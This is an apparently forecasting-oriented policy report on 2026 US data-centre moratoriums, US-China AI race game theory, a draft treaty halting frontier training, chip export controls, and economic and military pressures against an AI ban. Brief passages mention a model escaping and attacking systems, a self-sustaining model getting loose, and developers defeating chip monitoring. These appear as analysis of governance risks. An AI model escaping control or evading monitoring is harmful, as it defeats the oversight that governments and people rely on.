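*Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures* (Bonatesta, 2026) reports a count by Ballotpedia, which tracks US elections. Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* gives a lower figure, with 33 of 45 restrictive measures passed, but this was an incomplete tally from the morning after the vote, by a different tracker with its own list of measures. That tracker later counted 44 restrictive results. Both trackers agree on the one exception, the small town of Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for large developments.

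Only half of the 40 results stop or pause construction. Voters approved five full bans, 12 partial bans and three six-month moratoriums. Seven other approved measures set zoning or financial conditions, required a public vote on projects, or only expressed an opinion. In the remaining 13, voters rejected proposals in favour of data centres, seven of which were non-binding. Many of the partial bans apply only to sites that draw more than 25 megawatts (MW), so they allow ordinary data centres but block the huge "hyperscale" ones used for AI.

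Ohio had about half the measures. According to WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026), residents there complained chiefly about electricity bills, but also about noise, pollution, water use and officials who kept projects secret. In Texas, ranchers feared for their water. These objections are to the local effects of data centres, and a company could answer many of them by paying for its own power plant or building somewhere else. WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities* (2026) reports that Angela Huffman, who helped organise the opposition in Upper Sandusky, Ohio, says she does not oppose AI in general.

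In June, 88% of voters in Monterey Park, California, approved what the law firm McGuireWoods (2026) calls the first permanent ban on data centre construction passed by US voters. Voters in Mandan, North Dakota, were due to vote on another ban in December.

### Statewide pauses

Maine almost became the first state with a moratorium. Governor Janet Mills vetoed it on 24 April because it would have disrupted jobs tied to a project already under way, according to Reuters' *Factbox-A dozen US states weigh data center curbs; Maine governor vetoes bill* (2026). Legislators failed to override the veto.

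| State | Measure in 2026 | What it covers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maine | Bill to freeze approvals until November 2027 | 20 MW and over | Governor vetoed it in April |
| New York | Executive order pausing environmental permits | 50 MW and over, with exemptions | Runs for up to a year from 14 July |
| Oregon | Governor's directive pausing air and water permits | New or expanding data centres | Runs until July 2027 |
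| Texas | Pause on permits from September | Data centre projects | State resumed permits on 17 November |

Hochul's order in New York is milder than the one-year moratorium state legislators passed in June. Their bill covers data centres from 20 MW, exempts only public research and adds permanent rules, including 90% renewable energy by 2040, according to BTPM's *Push still on for more extensive data center legislation* (2026). In July, *Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium* (King, 2026) reported that she had until the end of the year to decide on the bill. Even if she signs it this month, it would restrict construction but leave every AI model available.

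Oregon's governor, Tina Kotek, has stretched her existing powers to restrict data centres. In September she paused projects on state land but said the state lacked authority for a wider moratorium, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Gov. Kotek pauses data centers on state land* (2026). A month later she told environmental regulators to stop issuing pollution permits to data centres. KLCC's *Gov. Kotek expands Oregon data center moratorium* (2026) notes that most large sites, on public or private land, cannot be built without those permits. Howard Lutnick had made similar use of export law against Anthropic in June.

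The Texas pause looks more like a campaign gesture. Governor Greg Abbott announced it in September, but an automated system kept issuing construction permits for a month, according to *Texas Lifts Short-Lived Data Center Moratorium Despite Clear Public Opposition* (Hawking, 2026). Two weeks after Abbott lost the election, the state resumed approvals, including one for a $24 billion SpaceX project. His successor, Gina Hinojosa, has promised a new moratorium when she takes office in January.

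### Computing power delayed or moved

The pauses threaten much of the data-centre capacity that developers have announced, but only a small share of what they are likely to build. *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America's Planned Data Centers* (Thomas, 2026) gets its figure by adding up the projects in nine states whose governors or governors-elect support a pause or have already imposed one. But many announced projects are speculative. *Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America's Data Center Pipeline* (Rystad Energy, 2026) forecasts that developers will complete only 121 of the 300 gigawatts (GW) announced for 2027–2030, and only 16% of those 121 GW still need approval.

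Rystad, an energy research firm, estimates that the pauses will delay about 1 GW of data centre capacity nationwide, or up to about 3 GW if Texas introduces a new one. If states kept their pauses for another year, the delay would exceed 10 GW, and the country would have about 170 GW at the end of 2029 instead of 177. Most of the delayed capacity would still open by the end of 2030.

That worst case is a shortfall of 4%. At the slowest rate of progress Barnett cites, a threefold gain in efficiency each year, better methods would make up for it in about two weeks. The comparison is rough, since data centres also serve customers and run software other than AI, but it suggests that pauses of this size would hardly slow the development of the most advanced models.

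The computing power due in 2027 is especially safe from these restrictions. Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen (2026) found in *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan* that about three-quarters of the capacity due that year in the 20 leading states was already under construction, and state law often protects projects that officials have approved. Most of the capacity planned for 2028 had not been started, so a long freeze in Texas could do more damage that year.

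Developers can also move. When Kotek blocked a data centre on state land in Salem, its developers submitted plans for private land nearby. Higgins's *In New York, a data center moratorium sparks questions* reports that Sid Jha, who runs a climate-risk company, expects projects to go to states with friendlier rules. Moving within the United States gets harder as more states introduce pauses, and Daniel Castro of ITIF warns that companies may build abroad instead. Neither Jha nor Castro gives figures, so it is unclear how much of the refused capacity moves elsewhere. Rystad thinks cost is the more lasting obstacle. Virginia, for example, will require data centres to commit to 14 years of grid payments and put up as much as $1.5 million per megawatt.

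### Whether local limits lead to national ones

Local opposition to data centres has quickly moved into state politics. In July, New Mexico legislators who proposed a moratorium were told by colleagues that it was "dead on arrival", according to KRWG's *New Mexico lawmakers draft data center ground rules for 2027 session* (2026). By September, Deb Haaland, now the governor-elect, had made a moratorium part of her platform. Ohio campaigners want to add a statewide limit to the state constitution in 2027. Officials have a strong reason to listen, since voters in Piqua, Ohio, removed three city commissioners who had approved a Meta project.

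Data centre bans have less support at the national level than in the states. Data Center Watch's *Support for Data Center Regulation Gains Ground in 2026 Midterm Elections* (2026) found that 35% of the winning governors it examined supported a ban or moratorium on data centres, but only 16% of the winners for Congress did, including some who want only a state or local ban. Most of the others preferred regulation. Congress can also meet the main complaint without a ban, by making data centres pay their own power costs. Bernie Sanders's bill for a national moratorium on construction would therefore struggle to pass even in the new Congress.

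State laws on models are more likely to shape federal law, but they would lead to more disclosure. California, New York and Illinois have settled on reports, incident notices and, in Illinois, yearly audits, and Trahan's draft builds on the same tools. The state laws no longer include the power to stop a release, so a federal law copied from them would not include it either.

In 2026, local restrictions are mostly a substitute for national ones. They give angry voters a result without requiring a decision on whether the models themselves are too dangerous. That could change if people came to fear the models as much as their electricity bills. In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, but the question combined the two, so it is unclear how many were worried about AI itself.

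## Rivalry with China and the attempts at an international agreement

Throughout 2026, American officials argued against national restrictions on the grounds that a country that stops developing advanced AI may lose its lead to a rival. That year the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and, by the American account, to keep humans involved in major military decisions. Neither agreement limits the models that companies may build or sell, and no treaty that does so could take effect before 2027. However, the rivalry has increased support in Congress for limits on selling AI chips to China.

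### The race as a two-player game

Suppose the United States and China each choose between pausing work on superintelligence and racing to build it. Because a race is dangerous, each would prefer that both pause rather than both race. But each country's best outcome is to race while the other pauses, and its worst is to pause while the other races. The table ranks the outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with the American ranking first.

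| | China pauses | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US pauses | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| US races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

In this prisoner's dilemma, the United States does better by racing whether China pauses (4 against 3) or races (2 against 1). China faces the same choices, so both race and get 2, although both would get 3 if they paused.

The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, used this reasoning in October 2025 to argue against a public call to prohibit superintelligence. According to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), the institute pointed out that Alibaba had just announced a $53 billion plan to pursue the technology. It argued that a moratorium by one country alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China".

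The American lead is short enough to make this a serious objection. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) estimates that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months after an American pause began. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) puts the lead at about seven months. These figures assume that Chinese developers would keep their pace without new American models to learn from. If those developers rely on distillation as much as Anthropic alleges, an American pause would slow them too, though probably not stop them.

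### When self-interest favours a moratorium

Roussel and colleagues, most of them philosophers at KU Leuven in Belgium, argue that the prisoner's dilemma describes only some of the possible situations. Two of them also work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence, but their argument rests on a few lines of algebra that anyone can check.

In their model, a state that wins the race safely gets a payoff of 1. A state that loses to a safe winner gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, so W = 1 means the winner takes everything. Racing makes a state more likely to win, but a state that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control of what it has built, a risk that pausing removes. If it loses control, both states lose C, measured in the same units as the payoffs.

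A state whose rival is pausing should pause too if

C ≥ (W / (1 − s)) × (1 − e^(−B)) × (1 − p) − 1.

Here s is the chance that a racing winner stays in control (0.85), and p is the state's chance of winning if both make the same choice. B measures the head start from racing and equals 1.5 in the paper's main case.

If two states are evenly matched and the winner takes everything, racing against a rival that pauses raises a state's chance of winning from 50% to 82% and its chance of a *safe* win from 50% to 69%, but it also creates a 12% chance of catastrophe. The 19-point increase in the chance of a safe win is not worth that risk if a catastrophe is more than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. The formulas give the following payoffs for one of the two states.

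| Outcome | C = 1 | C = 3 | C = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| It races, the rival pauses | 0.57 | 0.33 | −0.53 |
| Both race | 0.28 | −0.03 | −1.08 |
| It pauses, the rival races | 0.06 | −0.19 | −1.04 |

With C = 1, this is the prisoner's dilemma again. With C = 3, each state does best by copying the other, so a mutual race is stable, and so is a mutual pause if each trusts the other to keep to it. With C above about 8.9, a state does best by pausing whatever its rival does.

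A lead changes these thresholds. If one state has an 88% chance of winning when both make the same choice, it should pause even against a racing rival once C exceeds about 1.4, but the state behind should not join the pause until C reaches about 3.6. The leader in this model therefore has more reason to stop than the follower, whereas American officials treat their lead as a reason to continue. The paper gives no way to convert a seven-month lead into a probability of winning, so we can't say where the two countries stand relative to these thresholds.

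The model also assumes that if both states "pause", one of them still eventually builds superintelligence, without any risk, so the first row of the table never changes. If decades of research failed to make the technology safe, neither state would get the prize, and the model includes no payoff for that outcome. It is therefore a better argument for careful development by both sides than for a permanent ban like the one in Bernie Sanders's bill.

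### Trust, inspection and belief in the risk

A state that pauses needs to know whether its rival has done the same. If C is 3, the payoffs favour pausing when a state thinks there is at least a 48% chance that the other has paused. If C is 2, that chance must be at least 79%. Good inspection therefore matters most when governments are only slightly worried, which is also when they are least likely to pay for it. Roussel and colleagues leave verification out of the model, but concede in a footnote that a lack of verification could make a moratorium infeasible even if both states would gain from one.

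The 15% risk is a bigger problem for a forecast, because it comes from surveys of AI researchers and a government may believe a different figure. If officials put the risk at 5% but expect the same head start from racing, the threshold for C rises from 1.6 to 6.8, and at a risk of 1% it is about 38. The paper's own formula gives a much smaller increase, because it assumes that a state taking less risk also gains less speed. But officials who think the danger is exaggerated will regard most of a pause as wasted time, so they won't make that assumption.

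As evidence that governments are taking the danger more seriously, the paper cites open letters, opinion polls, the 2023 Bletchley summit and President Biden's order of that October, which required developers to share safety tests. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. He has said that ["whoever wins SI wins"], which implies a W close to 1. According to *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026), he would accept "reasonable" regulation, but not if it destroyed trillions of dollars of value. In the model's terms, Trump sees a large prize and considers C too small to justify giving it up.

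Finke makes a similar point with nuclear history. President Kennedy reportedly put the chance that the Cuban Missile Crisis would lead to nuclear war at one in three or higher, and governments that shared such fears later let international inspectors into their nuclear plants. Trump, by contrast, told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November that superintelligence was "almost completely good" but had some bad elements that needed watching, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

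### Requests at the United Nations

On 22 September Trump told the UN General Assembly that he rejected "any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI. The next day Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, asked the Security Council for international cooperation, as The Times of Israel's *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks* reports. Altman said that labs in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions alone, and Amodei warned that badly managed AI could endanger humanity.

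Amodei asked states to ban the use of AI to develop biological weapons, agree on common tests for models, improve verification and report serious accidents to one another, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). A government could have accepted all four requests without banning or heavily restricting advanced AI, because the first would prohibit only one use and the others would leave every model on the market.

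The United States opposed even a new global body. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said worries about control were ["not a reason to pause"] development, quoted in Financial Express' *AI leaders warn UN over 'killer robots'*. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for stronger regulation and emergency mechanisms, but said countries should be free to choose their AI technology. The Security Council can impose binding obligations on every UN member, but the United States and China can each veto them. Britain plans to put common standards at the centre of its G20 presidency, which does not begin until 2027.

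### What Trump and Xi agreed

Trump received Xi Jinping in Washington later that week. Beforehand, he wrote that both he and China wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Xi spoke of keeping AI under human control. The two governments set up a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and agreed to create a communication channel for AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups might stop disputes from escalating.

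The White House promised another exchange by November. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) interpreted this as the leaders' next meeting, in Shenzhen. They met there on 19 November, and Trump announced the next day that they had agreed on some "joint guardrails". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the only detail, that humans should always be involved in military decisions and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own.

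VOA notes that this agreement does not appear in any written statement from the talks. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how anyone would monitor the agreement, and they have yet to settle which operations count as major. Bessent also said it would not affect the competition for AI supremacy, in an interview covered by The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He repeated the race argument, calling American labs' position at the frontier the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

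If a model escaped and attacked systems in both countries, the incident channel would still give officials someone to call, and they might coordinate a response faster than they could have a year earlier. But the channel is for sharing news of accidents, and it does not commit either country to shutting anything down.

### A draft treaty

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) have drafted a much more ambitious agreement that would put a training ban like Barnett's into a treaty. Their November 2025 draft would stop progress towards superintelligence, potentially for decades, but leave existing AI in use. The United States and China would lead an executive council and press other countries to join. Scher and colleagues think a deal between only those two countries would fail within a couple of years, when the next developer caught up.

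The draft divides new training runs by size:

- Above 10^24 operations, nobody may train a model.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer needs approval and accepts monitoring.
- Below 10^22, there are no limits.

The upper limit is a tenth of the threshold in the EU's AI Act and in Sanders's bill. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, took about four times as much computation as the limit would allow, and China's largest model by October 2026 had used about 20 times as much. The limit is low partly because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous.

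Intelligence agencies and police would first locate the chips by combining sales records, mandatory reports, electricity use, whistleblowers' tips and surprise inspections. Nobody would be allowed to keep the equivalent of more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to these facilities, so that they could tell whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. The hope is that tamper-resistant devices on the chips will eventually take over much of this monitoring.

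Counting chips is not enough if researchers keep finding ways to train better models with fewer of them, so the draft also restricts research that would advance AI towards superintelligence or make cheating easier. Inspectors would enforce this partly by interviewing researchers. The research restrictions are the weakest part of the scheme because research is harder to detect than a data centre, which uses a lot of electricity. Countries that broke the rules would face sanctions and, as a last resort, the coalition would disrupt their projects.

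The authors acknowledge that the United States would give up its lead, inspections could leak secrets, and the world would lose some useful technology. They also say the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, propose that governments first build an "off switch", meaning the laws, institutions and monitoring needed for a halt, and decide later whether to use it. They also consider a world in which rivals hold AI back by threatening to sabotage each other's projects. That could slow development without any law, but it would risk war and would not count as a ban.

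The parties would also need to agree on how the treaty ends. Finke examined arms-control and environmental treaties and found that none specifies when it has achieved its purpose and should lapse. He recommends a fixed period, after which a new organisation would set the conditions for raising the limits. A country could leave in extraordinary circumstances on four months' notice, about as long as the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken. This exit clause would make signing less frightening for a government that might change its mind, but would also let a country prepare for a race while still a member.

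### Why no treaty can arrive before 2027

The closest thing to an official negotiation concerns autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules. Experts have two years to draft the rules, and governments have not decided whether they will be binding, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

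The Geneva text will therefore not be ready before late 2028, and states would still have to ratify any treaty based on it. It also covers a far narrower subject than a ban on advanced AI, and campaigners have worked on that subject for over a decade. No government has proposed a mandate for negotiating the MIRI draft.

Great powers can negotiate faster when they want to. In July 1963, after years of earlier talks, American, British and Soviet negotiators finished the treaty banning most nuclear tests in less than two weeks, but it didn't take effect until October. At the same pace, an AI treaty whose final negotiations began on 6 December 2026 would take effect in March 2027. For the US to join a treaty, two-thirds of the senators present must also vote for it.

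The two presidents have one more chance to make an announcement this year. Trump says Xi will attend the G20 summit in Miami on 14–15 December, according to Argumenty i Fakty's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). An official announcement can count for the restriction question even without a statute, so a joint decision to take advanced models out of use could qualify. But Trump has said he wants "moderate" regulation, and the most likely result on AI is another promise to talk.

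### Chip exports, the restriction that rivalry favours

Limits on chip exports avoid the problem in the payoff table, because they slow the rival while American developers continue. But they also reduce American chipmakers' sales, and the Trump administration has wavered over them for that reason. In December 2025 it agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip, then one generation behind its best, to approved Chinese customers. Lau and colleagues report that by 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia has since stopped H200 shipments to China. Bessent says Chinese firms ordered few of the chips because they want to build their own.

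Chinese developers could also rent American chips in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced an interim rule against this in mid-November. The rule took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives Chinese-owned companies more than a set amount of computing power. It also requires licences for most advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials fear smuggling.

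The limit equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At typical efficiency, that many chips would take about a year to complete 10^25 operations. A Chinese company can therefore still rent enough chips to run a service or train a small model, but too few to train a frontier model fast enough to compete.

The rule also attaches the licence to the chips and to what the data centre does with them, so it avoids the question of whether remote use is an export, which weakened the June order against Anthropic. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that even chips already installed abroad can need authorisation if their owner starts serving Chinese customers. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, but the rule applies in the meantime.

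Congress is close to going further. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that in early December the last committee chairman whose consent was needed agreed to put three chip measures into the annual defence bill. The AI Overwatch Act would stop sales to China of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which are a generation ahead of the H200, and anything comparable. Eastland says the ban would last at least 18 months, while Lau and colleagues describe an updated version as permanent. The Match Act would tighten limits on chipmaking machines, and the Chip Security Act would require exporters to track where advanced chips go.

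None of these measures would count under the restriction question, which excludes limits on access to AI chips, or under the enacted-law question, which requires a ban on AI itself. But they could make a later agreement easier to verify. Chip tracking and checks on data-centre customers are among the first things the MIRI draft needs, and Congress may now require both to beat China. However, a system that only the US government controls will not reassure the Chinese government about American data centres, and it will cover less of China's computing power as Chinese firms make more of their own chips.

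## Investment, military use and lobbying against restriction

Limits on chip exports leave American companies free to build and sell AI, but a ban at home would hurt those companies, the pension funds that own their shares and the armed forces that use their models. The industry has also spent tens of millions of dollars on elections. These pressures make a US law against advanced AI very unlikely while President Trump is in office, but they did not stop the Commerce Department from taking two Anthropic models offline in June 2026. Most of these pressures are much weaker in countries without an AI industry.

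### What a halt would cost the US economy

The Trump administration has argued that AI is too important to economic growth for regulators to hinder it. In November 2025, Trump's adviser David Sacks warned that a "reversal" of AI investment could cause a recession, Weigel (2025) reported in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*. Some economists had credited AI spending with half or more of US growth that year. Others, including a team at Goldman Sachs, later put the contribution at about zero, according to The Spokesman-Review's *This economic idea transfixed Wall Street and Washington* (2026).

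The estimates differ mainly in how they treat imports, because gross domestic product (GDP) counts only what a country produces. If a company spends $1 billion on a US data centre, including $750 million on foreign chips and servers, it directly adds only about $250 million to US GDP.

With a model of the US economy that the Federal Reserve uses, the economist Jason Furman (2026) estimates in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines* that building data centres had raised GDP by only about 0.3% by the third quarter of 2026. Rising share prices have also made households richer, so they spend more. Together the two effects add about 0.6% to GDP and lower the unemployment rate by about 0.3 percentage points. If both reversed, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the next year and a quarter of a point lower in the year after, which is well short of a recession.

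Furman warns that this is only one model, and a ban could do more damage than the reversal he simulated, because it would also take away the use of AI. That loss would probably be modest at first for the economy as a whole. Federal Reserve staff found in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) that most firms use AI lightly or not at all and that it has had little effect on productivity so far. They did most of their analysis in June, so firms may depend on AI more now.

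Most of the money for the AI build-out has yet to be spent. Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* (2026) cites a projection that the build-out will cost $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032, or 3.63% of US GDP a year. Barnett points out that investors are funding it on the assumption that models will keep improving. Even a pause on training that left today's models on sale would therefore hurt investors.

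### Who owns the shares

Anthropic sold shares to the public on 19 November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, in the largest stock market flotation on record (Associated Press, *Anthropic Set to Begin Trading as a $1.5 Trillion Company*, 2026). It raised more than $107 billion, including private sales to companies such as Google, Microsoft and Nvidia (WGCU, *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO*, 2026). Investors bought the shares even though the government had shut down Anthropic's two best models five months earlier, so they evidently thought a lasting ban was unlikely.

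Anthropic took in $33 billion in the first three quarters of 2026, thirteen times as much as a year earlier, according to The American Conservative's *Anthropic Completes Biggest IPO in History* (2026). It has also promised to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, according to Fortune's November article *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. That is about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate of $17 billion. If a ban ended Anthropic's sales, it could not keep those promises, and much of the loss would fall on the companies building its data centres.

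Many Americans have money in AI companies without having chosen to invest in them. The ten largest companies in the S&P 500 share index, eight of them in technology, make up about 40% of its value, compared with 29% at the peak of the dot-com bubble, according to Hindustan Times' *AI stock sell-off puts US retirement savings at risk*. Anyone whose retirement fund tracks the index indirectly owns shares in them. Equable Institute's *State of Pensions 2026* (2026) estimates that 8–10% of the assets of US public pension funds are in AI companies. InvestmentNews' *Public pensions still $1.13T short despite best funded status since 2009* (2026) puts that at $513 billion to $642 billion, which is probably an undercount.

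If those AI shares lost half their value, the pension funds would lose 4–5% of their assets, or about half of the return that Equable expects them to earn in 2026. The funds could absorb that loss, but a ban would probably lower other share prices too, and taxpayers would have to cover much of any shortfall.

Foreign governments are also exposed to a fall in AI shares. Norway's state investment fund, worth about $2.4 trillion, holds about a third of its shares in technology companies and pays for about a quarter of the national budget, according to iG's *Maior fundo soberano do mundo alerta contra bolha da IA* (2026). The fund estimates that a collapse in AI shares could cut its value by 35% (Dagens PS's *Världens största fond sårbar för AI-bubbla*). This gives Norway a good reason to fear an American ban. It gives Norway hardly any reason to avoid its own ban, because losing Norwegian customers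 would barely affect Nvidia's or Microsoft's share price.

On 5 November, two days after Democrats won control of Congress, companies in the S&P 500 lost $3 trillion in value. The Straits Times' *Nasdaq posts biggest daily drop in 19 months on fears of* (2026) attributes the fall to fears that new rules would slow data centre construction. That can't be the whole explanation, because the index had made its biggest gain in three months the day before, when investors already knew who had won. Still, a ban would threaten far more than construction schedules, so it would probably cause a bigger fall.

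A president can see within hours that a decision has made the market fall. In April 2025 Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, share prices plunged, and a week later he suspended many of the tariffs for 90 days. Investors did not prevent the tariffs, but they probably shortened them. They would have less influence over an AI ban if the market had already crashed for another reason, because the ban would then destroy less wealth. Such a crash is a real possibility. In the Federal Reserve's latest survey of financial risks, 87% of the 23 market contacts surveyed named AI, more than named any other risk, according to Money Talks News' *AI Just Topped the Fed's List of Financial Risks* (2026).

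### A military that uses the models

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. Maven, a Palantir system that uses AI to help find and select targets, helped their forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, Newsweek reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). Maven reportedly ran on Anthropic's Claude at the time, although Trump had ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology the day before the war began.

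If the reports are right, the Pentagon fought using a model that the president had just told it to drop. An army can't easily replace a model in the middle of a war, because it has to test the new one on classified data and retrain the people who rely on it. A government that depends on a model can even try to force the company to keep supplying it, as Pete Hegseth had threatened to do with Anthropic in February.

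Military dependence is a weaker obstacle to a ban on public use, because a government can exempt itself. In June, the Commerce Department let approved American organisations use Mythos 5 again while the public was still waiting for Fable 5. But an exemption would not replace the civilian sales that help pay for new models. Anthropic's agreement with the Pentagon was worth at most $200 million, less than 1% of what the company earned in the first nine months of 2026. If civilian sales stopped, the government would have to pay far more for better models or do without them, so defence officials have a reason to protect the commercial market as well as their own access.

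Military use can also turn people against AI. One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, Iran. Newsweek cites reports in which US officials blamed outdated intelligence, too much reliance on AI and warnings that had been ignored. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, and Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know whether Claude had played any part, according to The Next Web. The most visible official response to such fears so far is Trump and Xi's promise to keep humans involved in military decisions, which would not take any model out of use.

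### Political spending in the midterms

Two networks of political committees spent most of the money aimed specifically at AI policy. Leading the Future wants light national rules, and Public First wants stricter oversight. The spending and results figures come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, and the donor figures come partly from Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026).

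| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main donors | OpenAI's president Greg Brockman; the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | Anthropic; Dario Amodei |
| Spending on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |
| New York primary of Alex Bores | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

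The success rates are weak evidence of influence, because Leading the Future gave much of its money to candidates who were going to win anyway. Most of the candidates it backed in competitive races lost, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. The network spent more than $4 million on one of them, Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina.

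Leading the Future's main victory was the defeat of Bores, who wrote New York's law on frontier models, in a June primary. But the campaign against him also mobilised people who worry about AI safety, and OpenAI's employees objected so strongly that Brockman dropped a planned donation of $25 million. Both networks then largely withdrew from the general election. Only 5% of their direct spending went to contested general-election races, according to an analysis by The Intercept summarised by HR NEWS (2026) in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms*.

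Individual donors gave much more than the networks, with similarly poor results. Elon Musk spent about $224 million on Republicans in Texas alone, and they lost nearly every statewide race, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026). Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, but he then came out for state AI rules that its donors oppose. In the NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good, so a politician who sides with the industry takes a risk.

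The industry can still block a bill without a majority in Congress, because its allies only need to stop it at one stage. After the election, a spokesman for Leading the Future said that AI regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate".

Public First's money also does little to make a ban more likely. The network supports more oversight, and its largest known donor is a company that sells advanced AI. If every candidate it backed had won, Congress would have had more votes for testing and audits but few more for Bernie Sanders's proposed ban on superintelligence.

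Trump has been more protective of the industry than some of its leaders. When the heads of several leading AI companies called for slower development in September, he replied that strong regulation would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

On 4 November, the day after the elections, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and vice chair of Trump's AI task force, gave a similar warning. He said the administration wanted a framework that would give Americans confidence in AI companies. Otherwise, he expected "535 legislators writing a piece of regulation that could kill the industry" (Reuters, *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws*). Very few of Congress's 535 voting members have proposed anything so drastic. The main bipartisan bill, the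 FRONTIER Act, would require audits and let the Commerce Secretary suspend a company's AI development only if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". Michael's remark is better evidence of the administration's strategy than of Congress's plans. That strategy is to offer mild rules before Congress writes harsher ones.

### Models that would survive a ban

If a government banned closed models, people could in practice still run the open-weight models they had already downloaded. The best of these are some months behind the leading American models, so a ban would leave many users with lower-quality AI rather than none. Restrictions can also push people towards open-weight models. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* warned that the Biden administration's export rule could lead countries with limited access to American AI to adopt open-source models as an "escape hatch".

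Open-weight models are one reason to think governments will find AI harder to restrain the longer they wait. Barnett makes the general argument in *The Closing Window* (June 2026). He lists 15 developments that could leave a government unable to halt AI, and grades how hard each would be to reverse.

| | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | | Existing chips spread beyond tracking; new chip production spreads | Developers defeat the monitoring of chips |
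| Limits on training | Training becomes more efficient; new methods need less of it | Developers train across many small sites; limits on research fail | |
| Dangerous models | A developer trains one; someone releases one; a model that can sustain itself gets loose | | |
| Politics | | Society comes to depend on AI; power spreads to more countries | Companies gain influence; states refuse inspection; enforcement lacks credibility |

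Barnett thinks the window is already closing, because chips are spreading through smuggling and legal sales, researchers keep publishing better ways to train models across scattered sites, and companies are racing to automate AI research and build more capable models. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) supports part of this, arguing that better algorithms, gaps in enforcement and a growing grey market have already made it harder to control AI through chips.

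Barnett's institute wants a halt, so it has a reason to present the issue as urgent, and he admits that nobody can identify the point of no return in advance. His argument is also about whether a halt would work, not whether a government will order one. But the two are connected, because officials may see little point in taking on a powerful industry if the public can switch to a Chinese model the same evening.

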